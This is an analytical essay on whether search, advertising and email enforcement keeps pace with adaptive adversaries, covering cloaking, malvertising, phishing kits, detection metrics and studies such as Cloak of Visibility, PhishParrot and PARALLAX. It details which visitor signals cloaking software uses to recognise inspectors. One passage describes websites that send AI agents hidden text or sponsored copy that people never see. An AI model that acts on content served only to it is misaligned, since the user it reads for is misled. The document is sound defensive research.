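# Does Automated Policy Enforcement Keep Pace with Adaptive Adversaries?

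## Cloaking, malicious advertising and what keeping pace means

Search engines and advertising platforms enforce their rules about what may appear in results and advertisements mostly with software. They have little choice given the volume. Google's systems find 40 billion spam pages a day, according to Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*. Much of the abuse depends on cloaking, which means showing automated inspectors a harmless page and ordinary visitors a different one. Malvertising, the use of paid advertisements to deliver scams or malicious software, can pass a platform's review in the same way. The people behind both are adaptive adversaries, meaning that they observe what the enforcer (the search engine, advertising platform or AI company that applies a policy) blocks and change their behaviour in response.

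A Google search from 3 May 2011 shows how cloaking works. The eighth result for "bethenney frankel twitter" seemed to be a page about Bethenny Frankel, a television personality then in the news for selling her cocktail line. The excerpt under the link contained the search words, and Google's preview showed text and pictures of her because the site had sent them to Google's crawler, the program that fetches pages for the search index. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) report in *Cloak and Dagger* that when they clicked the link on a Windows computer, a chain of redirects took them to a page pushing fake antivirus software, with nothing about Frankel on it. When they returned to the link disguised as a search crawler, they got the site's innocuous home page. The site checked network addresses and served the celebrity page only to visitors that really came from Google.

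Google had inspected this page before listing it. The inspection failed because the scammer chose what Google would see, so analyzing the celebrity page better would not have helped.

### How enforcement works

Search engines use crawlers to fetch the pages they check, while advertisers submit their advertisements and wait for a decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may check an advertisement's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the page it links to. It usually finishes its review within 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Google has been shortening the wait, and by the end of 2025 it reviewed most advertisements in one common search format as soon as they were submitted, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

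A classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to break a rule, then does most of the checking. Google models its own on human reviewers' past decisions. Google says the score can draw on the age of the account, behavioural cues and patterns across a campaign, as well as the item itself. In a 2025 notice, it also lists user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings among the evidence it considers (Google, 2025). Complaints are especially useful against cloaking because they come from people who saw the real page.

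The enforcer acts when a classifier's score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more abuse but also more honest business. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* explains that cases needing context go to trained staff, whose decisions become training data for the next version of the classifier. Google's search staff similarly study how a piece of spam got past the automated systems and then adjust detection to catch similar spam, according to *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*.

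A page that breaks the search rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. An advertisement that breaks the rules does not run, and repeated violations put the whole account at risk. For a list of policies that includes tobacco, clickbait and personal loans, Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* prescribes a warning, then a three-day hold, a seven-day hold and finally suspension. Google punishes cloaking more severely. *Circumventing systems* gives the example of a site that shows Google a clothing sale but sells guns to everyone else. Google suspends such advertisers on detection, without warning, and permanently bars them from advertising with it. The same penalty applies to people who open new accounts after a suspension.

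Advertisers can appeal, and owners of penalised websites can ask for reconsideration once they have fixed the problem. Google reinstates suspended advertisers only in what it calls compelling circumstances. Some must first pass advertiser verification, an identity check normally required before advertisements can run, and they lose the right to appeal after three failed attempts. Meta may review approved advertisements again while they are live, and it says that its review may miss violations.

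Enforcers describe all this only in outline because adversaries can exploit the details. In 1999 Google's founders published a paper on PageRank, their method of ranking pages partly by the links that point to them. Spammers read it and began paying each other for links. Google says the episode taught it to withhold detail.

### Measuring a classifier

Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are violations, and it depends heavily on where one looks. In the spring of 2011, Wang and colleagues found that cloaked pages made up about 1.1% of Google's top hundred results for trending searches, 9.4% for searches about drugs, and 61% for the query "viagra 50mg canada".

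These measures are easy to confuse because each has a different denominator. Wang and colleagues checked by hand 317 Google results that their system had flagged as cloaking and judged 29 to be benign, which they reported as 9.1% false positives. In the terms above, that is a precision of about 91%. The false positive rate would be the number of mistakes divided by all the benign results, flagged or not, and would be far smaller. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses "enforcement precision" in yet another way, for the finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so there could still have been a hundred million wrongful removals or more.

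Recall is the hardest to establish, because nobody has a list of the violations that got through. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion advertisements blocked or removed and states that Google stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage is a share of the advertisements Google caught, so it excludes any that ran undetected and does not measure recall, even though Google also words it as 99% of all "policy-violating ads". Facebook (2021) acknowledged the same limitation in a similar figure. The share of removed hate speech that its systems had found before any user reported it had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but the company wrote that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

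### The early history of cloaking

People in the search trade were using the word "cloaking" by 1999. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Danny Sullivan wrote in September 2000 that every major firm he knew of that sold search rankings on a performance basis used cloaking. Text that ranked well was often very different from the page a business wanted its customers to read, so firms wrote one version for the crawler and another for people.

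Two computer scientists at Lehigh University introduced the standard method of detecting cloaking, in what Wang and colleagues call the earliest study of cloaking that they knew of. The method is to fetch a page once while posing as a crawler and once while posing as a browser, then compare the copies. However, the two copies of an innocent page can also differ. A college may feature a different professor on its home page at every visit, and some sites leave advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which helps a search engine that ranks by links.

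In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Wu and Davison therefore tried to separate harmless differences from those likely to deceive a ranking algorithm. A first filter compared the crawler's copy of each page with the browser's and discarded pages where the crawler's copy had no suspicious surplus of words or links. The system downloaded two more copies of each remaining page, and a classifier used 162 features of the four copies. On hand-labelled pages, it reached a precision of 93% and a recall of 85%. Wu and Davison then applied the system to links from the Open Directory Project, a large catalogue of websites, and estimated that more than 50,000 of the pages cloaked deceptively. The precision and recall are good, but they were measured on pages collected before any cloaker could have studied the test.

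By the end of that year some spammers were already hiding from investigators as well as from crawlers. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes pages that showed their spam only to people who had clicked on a search result. Someone who went straight to the address, as a spam investigator might, saw a "page not found" message or a notice that the host had already deleted the page for abuse. A few visitors landed on a fake spam-reporting site that asked for their name and email address.

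Wang and Ma, who worked at Microsoft Research, treated cloaking itself as evidence of spam. Their scanner visited each suspect page twice, once through a search result and once directly, and flagged it if the two visits led to different places. They reasoned that good websites almost never do this. They used the method to search the network neighbourhoods of known offenders and identified over 10,000 spam pages. Because rotating advertisements and temporary network faults could also produce a difference, people made the final judgement.

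By 2011, cloakers could sort visitors by whether they had visited before, their user agent, the page they came from and their IP address, according to Wang and colleagues. The researchers tested 20,000 cloaked results and found that more than half checked for Google's IP addresses. Their system still caught these pages because scammers have to show the scam to visitors who look like customers to make money.

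### Three senses of keeping pace

The most obvious meaning of "keeping pace" is high recall, or catching most individual violations. Enforcers tend to report how much they removed, which is weak evidence of recall. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributes the recent fall to more accurate enforcement and says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. That may well be right, but the same figures would also fit a drop in abuse, or abuse that had become harder to detect.

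One can ask instead whether total harm is steady or falling. Facebook (2019) compared measuring this to measuring air pollution, where a regulator samples the air and reports what share of it is nitrogen dioxide. Facebook samples the content that people viewed, has reviewers label it, and reports the share of views that went to violating material, which it calls "prevalence". Because the sample is drawn from views rather than items, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter it than a post with one. Prevalence includes violating content that Facebook caught too late, that sat in a queue, that reviewers misjudged or that nobody noticed.

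Prevalence is a better measure of harm than a removal count, but it has weaknesses. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from about 0.2% of views to about 0.15% in late 2025, which Meta credits to changes in its detection technology. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise, which Meta attributes to a change in how it trains the reviewers who label the sample. Harm can also grow while prevalence stays steady if total viewing grows. A fall on one platform may also reflect displacement, in which blocked abuse moves to another account, country or service. For scam advertisements, Meta's summary gives only counts. Meta removed 159 million in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

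In the remaining, economic sense, enforcement keeps pace if it makes abuse unprofitable. Wang and colleagues applied this test at the end of their study. Most cloaked results kept their high rankings for at least 12 hours, so cloaking would be profitable as long as getting a page into the results cost less than the page earned from 12 hours of traffic. They believed that it probably was profitable, and that search engines would have to remove pages faster to change that.

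An enforcer can make violations unprofitable even if it misses most of them. Suppose a scammer spends $50 to prepare each advertisement, counting the account, the website and the fee, and each one that gets past review earns $70 in total. If the scammer submits 100 and the enforcer catches only 40, recall is low, but the 60 that get through earn $4,200 against costs of $5,000, so the scammer loses $800. At those prices, the enforcer needs to catch only 29 in 100 for the scheme to lose money.

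Now suppose that each submission costs $1 to prepare. An enforcer that catches 95 of 100 has excellent recall, but the five that survive earn the scammer $350 on $100 spent, which is a good reason to submit 10,000. Total harm then grows a hundredfold while recall stays at 95%. The scheme loses money only if the enforcer catches at least 99 of every 100.

### Three views and where they part

One view is that enforcement always trails, because adversaries can learn to recognise an inspector and show it something harmless. A more hopeful view is that enforcers can hold abuse down, but not eliminate it, by combining many kinds of evidence and making each attempt harder. A third view is that the enforcer's incentives matter more than the technical contest, because a company that earns money from advertisements, or loses it by rejecting honest customers, will tolerate whatever amount of abuse is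 most profitable.

The disagreement depends on four questions. The first is how long the detection lag is, meaning the time between the start of an abuse and the enforcer's action against it. If the problem is that adversaries can recognise inspectors, the lag should stay long however hard an enforcer tries, but if the problem is incentives, it should shrink once a regulator makes delay expensive. The second is how far a low base rate limits what a classifier can do. Where violations are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged items are innocent, so a company may leave its threshold high for reasons other than greed. The third is how much each round costs each side, since abuse is much easier to hold down when a new attempt costs $50 than when it costs $1. The fourth is whether retraining catches up with adaptive adversaries, or whether they have changed their methods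 again by the time the new classifier is running.

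## The case that enforcement always trails because inspectors can be recognised

People who expect enforcement always to trail argue first that once the enforcer deploys an inspector, the adversary can study it before deciding what to show it. The adversary also learns from every removal. If Google drops one of a scammer's fifty pages and leaves the rest alone, the scammer can look for what set that page apart.

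The inspector also has the harder task. To see the page a victim sees, it has to resemble a victim in every respect the cloaker might check: the network it connects from, the browser it runs, the link it followed and what it does on arrival. The cloaker needs to find only one difference. Mistakes also do less harm to the cloaker. An enforcer that wrongly blocks an honest shop harms a customer and may face an appeal, whereas a cloaker that mistakes a shopper for an inspector loses one possible sale. Cloakers can therefore turn away anyone who looks slightly odd.

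### What cloaking software checks

The best evidence for this view comes from researchers who obtained the tools. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, searched underground forums for cloaking products and got hold of the ten that members discussed most. The products cost from $167 to $13,188 and ranged from add-ons for WordPress sites to a customised web server. Forum members had mentioned the most popular one 623 times, and its developer answered support questions and advertised special offers there.

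The software read signals about the visitor's network, the visitor's browser, and the context of the visit. The table shows how many of the six most sophisticated packages could read each signal.

| Kind | Signal | How it separates inspectors from customers | Packages (of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet address | Many crawlers use known ranges of addresses | 6 |
| Network | Name registered for the address | A lookup may return the name of a search company | 4 |
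| Network | Country | The inspector may be outside the country that the scam targets | 4 |
| Browser | Declared name of the browser | Well-behaved crawlers announce themselves | 6 |
| Browser | Ability to run JavaScript, the code inside web pages | Simple crawlers only download the page | 3 |
| Context | Page the visitor came from | Customers arrive from a search, inspectors often do not | 6 |
| Context | Words the visitor searched for | A customer's search matches what the page sells | 2 |
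| Context | Earlier visits in the past day | Inspectors tend to come back | 2 |
| Context | Order and timing of clicks | Crawlers often save a link and open it later | 2 |

Four of the ten packages came with a list of addresses to avoid, and three of those lists were copies of one from a subscription service that cost $350 a year. The service updated its list twice a day. At the time, the list held 54,166 addresses, about 40% of them Bing's, 28% Yahoo's and 10% Google's. Subscribers could also have their websites report every visitor to a central server, which the service recommended for spotting new crawlers quickly. In principle, a crawler detected on one scammer's site would soon be recognised on all of them. But the researchers later learned that some of the sites they had crawled relied on this list, and their own addresses never appeared on it.

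The remaining list was much cruder. It covered 51.7 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and people, including 30 security companies, the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club and the whole of MIT. A scammer who used it lost every potential customer at MIT to avoid a few researchers, which is a small loss if the customers are spread over the rest of the internet.

An enforcer can sometimes take a signal away. Since 2013, Google has encrypted search results for logged-in users, so the sites they click on no longer learn what they searched for. Invernizzi and colleagues found that checks on search words had lost most of their importance as a result. But many other signals remain, such as a visitor's screen size and installed fonts, and the packages left most of them unused. The researchers' explanation was that sellers only need a method that works and have no reason to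 develop a better one without outside pressure.

### A detector built to defeat the packages

The team then built a detector meant to get past every check it had found. The detector visited each address 33 times, three times with each of 11 browsing profiles. The simplest profile was a bare crawler that identified itself as Google's and connected from Google's network. The most lifelike were a desktop browser on a home connection and a simulated phone on a mobile network. Both arrived through a Google search page and clicked on the largest element.

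A classifier compared the copies by their wording, structure, images, topics and screenshots, and by the chain of requests each visit set off. The researchers trained and tested it on 94,946 labelled addresses. Of these, 75,079 were popular websites they presumed honest, and 19,867 were storefronts selling counterfeit luxury goods, taken from an earlier study of cloaking.

The classifier was 95.5% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.9%, but labelling every page innocent would have been 79% accurate on the same data. Its recall was 82%, so it missed nearly one storefront in five, even though its designers had taken the cloaking software apart beforehand. Some of these misses were errors in the labels, since a number of the storefronts had gone offline or did not cloak at all.

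Next, the researchers ran the detector on 135,577 unlabelled addresses from Google, collected using search terms and advertising topics that attract abuse. It flagged as cloaked 11.7% of the top hundred search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile software. If the error rates from the labelled pages held here, about one in six flagged advertisements was not cloaked, but the detector would have missed about as many that were, so 4.9% is still a fair estimate, though only for these high-risk topics. The team did not track how long the advertisements stayed up, so the figure does not show that Google failed to catch them eventually.

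Almost half of the cloaked advertisements checked for JavaScript, and 18% waited for a click. In their conference slides, Invernizzi and colleagues estimate that an inspector that varied only its address, browser name and referring page would have exposed a fifth of the cloaked search results and a quarter of the cloaked advertisements. Those had been the standard checks only a few years earlier. Cloakers had also changed how they delivered the scam. About 61% of the cloaked advertisements altered the page itself without redirecting anyone, so Wang and Ma's 2006 scanner, which looked for visits that ended in different places, would have missed them.

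In the paper's closing discussion, Invernizzi and colleagues concede much of the pessimists' case, writing that as cloaking grows more specialised, "it becomes difficult for defenders to keep pace with the cloaking arms race". They considered their system good enough for the cloaking of its day but expected cloakers to add new checks, such as one for particular mobile carriers. They advised enforcers to re-examine regularly which browsing profiles they need.

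A classifier of this kind also needs new labelled examples whenever cloakers change their methods. The team tried grouping pages without labels, but recall fell to 61% and the false positive rate rose to 9.7%. The only limit on cloakers they point to is that each additional check on visitors also turns away some real customers.

### Why two copies of a page are hard to compare

The 2016 detector, like Wu and Davison's before it, used cross-view detection, which compares the copies of a page that different visitors receive. Innocent differences between the copies were still the main difficulty. A detector has to tolerate some of them to avoid flagging a large part of the web, but if it tolerates all of them, a cloaker can make small changes undetected. Some of the false positives in the 2016 study came from pages that their owners had revised between visits. Others came from a security service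 that sometimes stopped the crawler with a browser-check notice.

One remedy is to measure how much a page varies when the visitor stays the same, which is why *Cloak of Visibility* made three visits per profile. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) develops the idea more rigorously in a system named PARALLAX. The paper examines whether websites send AI agents, programs that read web pages on a user's behalf, the page that the user would have seen. Agents from the large AI companies normally give a name such as ChatGPT-User when they request a page, so websites can easily tell them from people.

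PARALLAX requests a page with the Chrome browser, then under 15 other names in random order, and then with Chrome again, all within a minute or two. For each name it calculates

Δ = min(d(C₁, A), d(C₂, A)) − d(C₁, C₂)

Here A is the copy that the website sent to the agent, and C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies. The difference d between two copies is the share of their five-word sequences that do not occur in both. Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10 because a headline changed in between. If the agent's copy differs from the closer of them by 0.12, then Δ is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the system ignores the difference. If the agent's copy differs by 0.40, then Δ is 0.30 and the system flags the page. A second measure catches short insertions in long pages by counting text that only the agent received.

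As a control, the system also makes a third Chrome request at a random point in the sequence. A website has no reason to treat this request differently from the other two, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. The researchers set their thresholds to limit false alarms to at most 1% of websites.

The placebo shows that a simple comparison can mislead. When Chen and colleagues simply compared every copy with the first Chrome copy, they flagged the placebo on 7.2% of websites and the AI names on 7.7% to 8.9%, so nearly all of the apparent special treatment was ordinary change. With the full method, false alarms fell to 0.9% of websites. The system also found 97% of the changes the researchers had planted in test pages, compared with only 77% without the correction for a page's own variation.

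This is a large improvement on the earlier methods, and it suggests that innocent change is a manageable problem. It is weaker evidence about adversaries because the researchers planted the changes themselves. Some were only a few words long, but nobody was trying to stay below the thresholds. PARALLAX also reads only text, so it would miss a scam that a cloaker put into a picture.

### How often recognition leads to deception

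Websites can deceive an inspector they recognise, as the pessimistic argument shows, but PARALLAX found that few popular ones do. Across 4,705 popular websites, a visitor using the name ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74%, a refusal on 21% and altered content on 5%. Much of the altered content was unrelated to AI, since an unknown research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of the websites.

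Chen and colleagues read the suspicious passages themselves and found four websites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. Three had harmless text, either documentation or introductory notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it sent to AI agents but not in the page it sent to people and Google's crawler.

Even the refusals were due more to suspicion of impostors than to hiding, since the researchers were only using the agents' names. When they used Anthropic's real page fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes, to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% of them. A refusal is also a much smaller problem for an inspector than cloaking, because a refusal makes it obvious that the page has not been inspected.

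Popular websites have reputations to protect and mostly nothing to hide, so this is weak evidence about scammers. Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords and card details, are more relevant. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits for building phishing sites, all seen between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 284 (21.8%) made no attempt to avoid inspection. Another 46.1% used lists of blocked addresses, and 126 kits contained an identical set of files for turning away unwanted visitors. Some blocked any network with the word "University" in its owner's name. The methods hardly changed over the period.

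Ousat and colleagues conclude that most kits are predictable and should be easy to detect, which may be too optimistic. Criminals who keep the same methods for three years may have had no need for better ones, a point made in the 2016 study about sellers of cloaking software. The sample also includes only kits that had been found, and the researchers acknowledge that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. Still, the pessimists assume that adversaries study every removal and respond to it, which a large share of real phishers evidently don't do.

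Some advertisers use an even simpler trick, related to cloaking, that does not require them to recognise anyone. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) examines news-outlet advertisements that look like articles. Some of the advertisers' websites had front pages that appeared to belong to an architectural firm or a manufacturer, while the advertised address on the same website led to a deceptive article. An inspector who checks only the front page will be fooled, but one who follows the link from the advertisement will see the article.

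### Crawlers that adapt

An inspector with a fixed set of disguises has an obvious weakness, which is that cloakers can learn them. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, describe a crawler that chooses a disguise for each address with the help of a language model. It works in four steps:

1. The crawler makes a plain visit and records the website's registration details, its responses and the structure of the page.
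2. It searches a database of earlier visits for similar websites.
3. It gives the language model five similar cases in which a disguise had worked and five in which the website had hidden its content. The model proposes a browser, a country and a type of network.
4. The crawler returns in that disguise and passes whatever it receives to a phishing detector.

The database started with 624 successful and 1,223 failed visits, which three security engineers had labelled. During the test, the system added a case whenever its disguise exposed a phishing page that ordinary crawlers had missed.

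In a test on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025, PhishParrot proposed 91 different disguises. Three existing phishing detectors reached accuracies of 92.7%, 84.7% and 86.7% with its pages, compared with 58.9%, 50.8% and 54.6% with the pages that a standard crawler fetched from an American data centre. By the study's count, 53% of the addresses were harmless, so calling every address harmless would have been about as accurate as two of the detectors were with the standard crawler.

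The researchers also tried disguising the crawler as an ordinary user chosen at random from 510 combinations of device, browser, country and network. This barely helped. Accuracy was 64.4% with the best detector and below 55% with the other two. The gain came from matching the disguise to the scam, evidently because phishers were looking for particular victims rather than any human visitor. More than half of the disguises that the language model proposed used a home connection in Japan.

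Nakano and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model and the cheapest of the three they tried. It cost about $0.002 per address, and a complete check took 17 seconds on average. The three models' accuracies were within about two percentage points, which suggests that the record of past cases matters more than the power of the model.

The figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. The researchers counted an address as phishing only if at least five of the roughly 90 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. A phishing site that hid from both those engines and PhishParrot would have counted as harmless, and PhishParrot's failure to flag it would have counted as correct. The test was also too short to show how phishers would respond once they knew about the system.

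Disguising an inspector doesn't help if the enforcer hasn't found the website. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of finding fake shopping sites aimed at Japanese customers. Its crawler, which does not use a language model, runs a web search and uses a classifier to pick out pages that look like fake shops. It then combines frequent words from those pages with typical bait such as "deep discount" or "in stock", and searches again.

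Both this crawler and a conventional one began with the same six search phrases. The conventional one repeated them and found nothing new after its second round. After three further rounds, the adaptive crawler had reached 229 websites on average, compared with 30 for the conventional one. The adaptive crawler found 85 new websites in the first of those rounds, 87 in the second and only 29 in the third, partly because its search terms had drifted towards general shopping words like "shipping" and "order".

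Most of the 229 were not fake shops, since the classifier flagged only about a third of the pages in each of the later rounds. On a test set of 42 pages, the classifier caught every fake but also flagged three of the eight pages that were not fake. Karasawa and colleagues acknowledge that cloaking remains a problem for their crawler, but they show that an enforcer can use each discovery to find more, so both sides can learn from every round.

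### Detection in the victim's browser

The main reply to this argument is that cloakers make money only if victims see the real page, as Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2011. A detector that receives the same page as victims will therefore receive the scam. PhishParrot tries to obtain that page by imitating victims. The alternative is to run the detector in the victim's own browser, where it doesn't need to imitate anyone.

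In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) built such a detector as a Chrome extension. When a user clicks on a search result or an advertisement, the extension fetches from a server a compact summary of the page shown to crawlers, and compares it with a similar summary of the page shown to the user. The contents of the user's page never leave the computer, although this version sent the server the page's address. Each summary uses 64 bits for the text and 64 for the layout, so the comparison is quick, and the whole check delayed the user by about a tenth of a second.

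On 6,503 labelled pages, the method had a recall of 97.1% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. One of the cloaked advertisements it found took students who clicked on it to an essay-writing service but showed Google's crawler a page about a hotel.

These results are better than those of the 2016 detector, but they come from an easier test. Duan and colleagues collected their pages with automated browsers that posed as users and crawlers, without using Google's IP addresses or real users' connections. Their data may therefore leave out pages that cloaked by IP address, which a detector in the browser is supposed to be best at catching.

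The server was also slow to collect data on new pages. When a user visited an address it had no record of, the server returned no result and began a series of five hourly crawls of the page. Google's *Chrome Security* reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes. Most such sites would have disappeared before the second crawl.

Invernizzi and colleagues had proposed two versions of the same idea. In one, the search engine would attach to each link a short summary of what its crawler had seen, and the browser would warn the user if the page looked very different. In the other, browsers would send anonymous summaries to the search engine, which would crawl a mismatched page again and remove it from the results if the mismatch remained.

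They saw problems with both. A cloaker could keep the difference small, perhaps by adding only a button, although such a discreet scam would also get fewer clicks. News pages would set off false warnings whenever the crawler's copy was out of date. People could submit false summaries to get a rival's page removed. The search engine would therefore have to go by the majority of visitors, and many pages have too few.

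Google's own solution checks the page on the user's computer, without the comparison. Chrome 137, released in 2025, includes a small language model, Gemini Nano, that looks for signs of a scam in the page the user has opened. It passes these signs to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, which decides whether the page is a scam. Google says this lets it "see threats when users see them" and block attacks that its crawlers have not reached.

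*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the browser loads a suspect page in a frame within the user's session. The website then receives a real person's IP address, browser and language settings, so there is much less evidence that the page is being analysed.

A detector that judges the victim's page directly doesn't need a second copy to compare it with, so innocent differences between copies no longer matter. Adversaries can still adapt, because anyone can install Chrome and test different versions of a scam on it. But they now have to change what the victim reads, not just who gets to read it, and a page that looks harmless enough to pass may also be less persuasive.

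This defence depends on a person opening the page. Chen and colleagues observe that users who clicked through a cloaked search result always saw the version meant for people, whereas someone who sends an AI agent to read a page sees only the agent's answer. They recommend that services which answer questions from the web also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. For pages that no person opens, the enforcer must again compare two versions of the page.

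## The case that enforcement can hold abuse down

People who think enforcement can hold abuse down accept that adversaries will sometimes evade detection. They argue that enforcement should not be judged by whether it catches everything, because users care how often they run into abuse and scammers care whether the attempts that succeed pay for the ones that fail. Gurley and Allen (2026) take this view in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom. After interviewing people who had worked against fraud inside online platforms, they describe the right benchmark as "not perfection, but deterrence".

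The technical part of the argument is that layered checks catch scams that a single check would miss. Suppose an enforcer checks an advertiser's account history, payment details and web page, and each check misses 30% of scams. If the checks fail independently, only 2.7% of scams get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Even if cloaking makes the page check useless, the other two still stop 91%. But the checks may not fail independently. Three classifiers that all read the page the crawler fetched will fail together on a cloaked page, so adding more of them helps very little.

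Gurley and Allen's interviewees also said that repeat offenders place most fraudulent advertisements, and that fraudsters try different platforms to find the easiest. A platform can therefore drive many of them away just by being harder to abuse than its competitors, although some of the fraud then moves to other platforms.

### Google's advertising system in 2011

In *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, Sculley, Otey and colleagues at Google (2011) describe the layered system the company then used to find advertisements that led to counterfeit goods, phishing, malicious software, deceptive billing and other abuses. A crawler fetched the pages behind the advertisements, and many models scored each advertisement using its wording, the page's layout, any redirects and the account's history. When the combined scores gave a confident answer, the system blocked or allowed the advertisement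 automatically. It could send doubtful cases to trained reviewers.

The team's main technical difficulty was that almost all advertisements were honest. A standard linear classifier gives each advertisement x a score ⟨w, x⟩, which is the sum of its features multiplied by learned weights w. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the examples. If nearly all the examples are honest, they dominate the total, and a classifier can do well on it while missing most of the abuse. Sculley and colleagues trained on pairs instead, each with one violating advertisement x₊ and one honest advertisement x₋. The error for a pair was

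max(0, 1 − (⟨w, x₊⟩ − ⟨w, x₋⟩))

The model trains on pairs of one violating and one honest advertisement, so the honest majority doesn't dominate training. The loss for a pair is zero once the violating advertisement scores at least one point higher than the honest one. Training on pairs raised recall by as much as 15% at the strict threshold Google used for automatic blocking.

Google trained a separate model for each kind of abuse, using only honest advertisements as counterexamples, because one advertisement could break several rules at once. For the hardest kinds, a coarse model first discarded clearly honest advertisements, and specialised models then examined the rest. This two-stage approach caught more abuse than a single model at the same high precision. The team rescaled the published charts to protect sensitive data, so the size of the improvement is unclear, and the paper doesn't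 give the share of abusive advertisements Google was catching.

Human experts did much of the adapting. Sculley and colleagues had tried cheap crowdsourced labels, but their quality was too low to use. When a new kind of scam appeared, an expert could search for examples and train a new model with a few dozen labels. Experts could also write a rule by hand and have it running within minutes. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall effect, but they covered the period before a model was ready. The system monitored each rule and removed it when it stopped working.

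The experts also labelled a sample of the advertisements already running, which let Google estimate how much abuse it was missing. The system sorted advertisements into bins by how suspicious they looked and whether they were new, recently blocked or already running. It could then draw more from the bins that mattered most, whereas a uniform random sample would have wasted the experts' time on honest advertisements. Within each bin, it favoured widely seen advertisements by dividing each one's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and picking those with the highest results.

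A correction then removed the bias. Suppose an advertisement needed a result above 50,000 to enter the sample. One with a million views would be certain to enter and would count as a million views. One with 200 views would have a 1 in 250 chance of entering, and if it did, it would count as 50,000 views because it stood for 250 advertisements like it. Sculley and colleagues report that the whole scheme increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster.

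The paper leaves out the crawler, the part of the system that cloaking targets. If a reviewer opened a scam page from a network the cloaker recognised, they would see the harmless version and label the page as honest. Google's estimate of its recall would then have been too high.

### Email spam

Email filtering is the best long-run evidence for the optimists. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. Gmail has over 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. These figures imply that about 14 million unwanted messages reach inboxes each day, or one per user every six months. That seems low, and Google does not explain there how it counts the unwanted messages its filter missed.

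Independent tests avoid this problem because the testers know which messages are spam. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested eleven filters for Virus Bulletin, a company that certifies security products. They sent the filters 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones over 16 days in May 2026. Eight of the filters caught between 99.90% and 99.99% of the spam without blocking any legitimate mail. The worst, an open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate messages.

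These results probably overstate how well the industry's filters work. Half of the products took part privately, and their scores remain unpublished. A filter that made no errors on 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.25%. At that rate, someone who gets 40 legitimate messages a day would lose one every ten days. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) cautions that a filter that catches 98% of the spam in its test will not necessarily catch 98% of a customer's.

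Still, the best filters have stayed good for a long time. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99% of the spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), with no false positives, and 99.98% in May 2026, again with none. The two tests used different messages, so the small difference isn't evidence of a decline, but a filter that was losing to adaptive adversaries should have become visibly worse in ten years. Adversaries kept adapting. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

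Email filters have an advantage over advertising reviewers because a spammer cannot show the filter a different message from the one the victim receives. Some spammers have responded by moving the harmful part out of the message. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email that arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used service for tracking work requests, and so passed the checks on its sender. Another came from a business account that criminals had probably taken over, and carried a harmless-looking Word document with a link to the phishing page. Once the scam is on a web page, the spammer can cloak it, and the filter has the same problem as an advertising platform.

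### Google's advertising figures for 2025

Google's recent record on advertising is harder to interpret. The table combines Google's figures for 2022 with those PPC Land gives for later years.

| Year | Advertisements blocked or removed | Advertiser accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.2 billion | 6.7 million |
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 12.7 million |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 39.2 million |
| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million |

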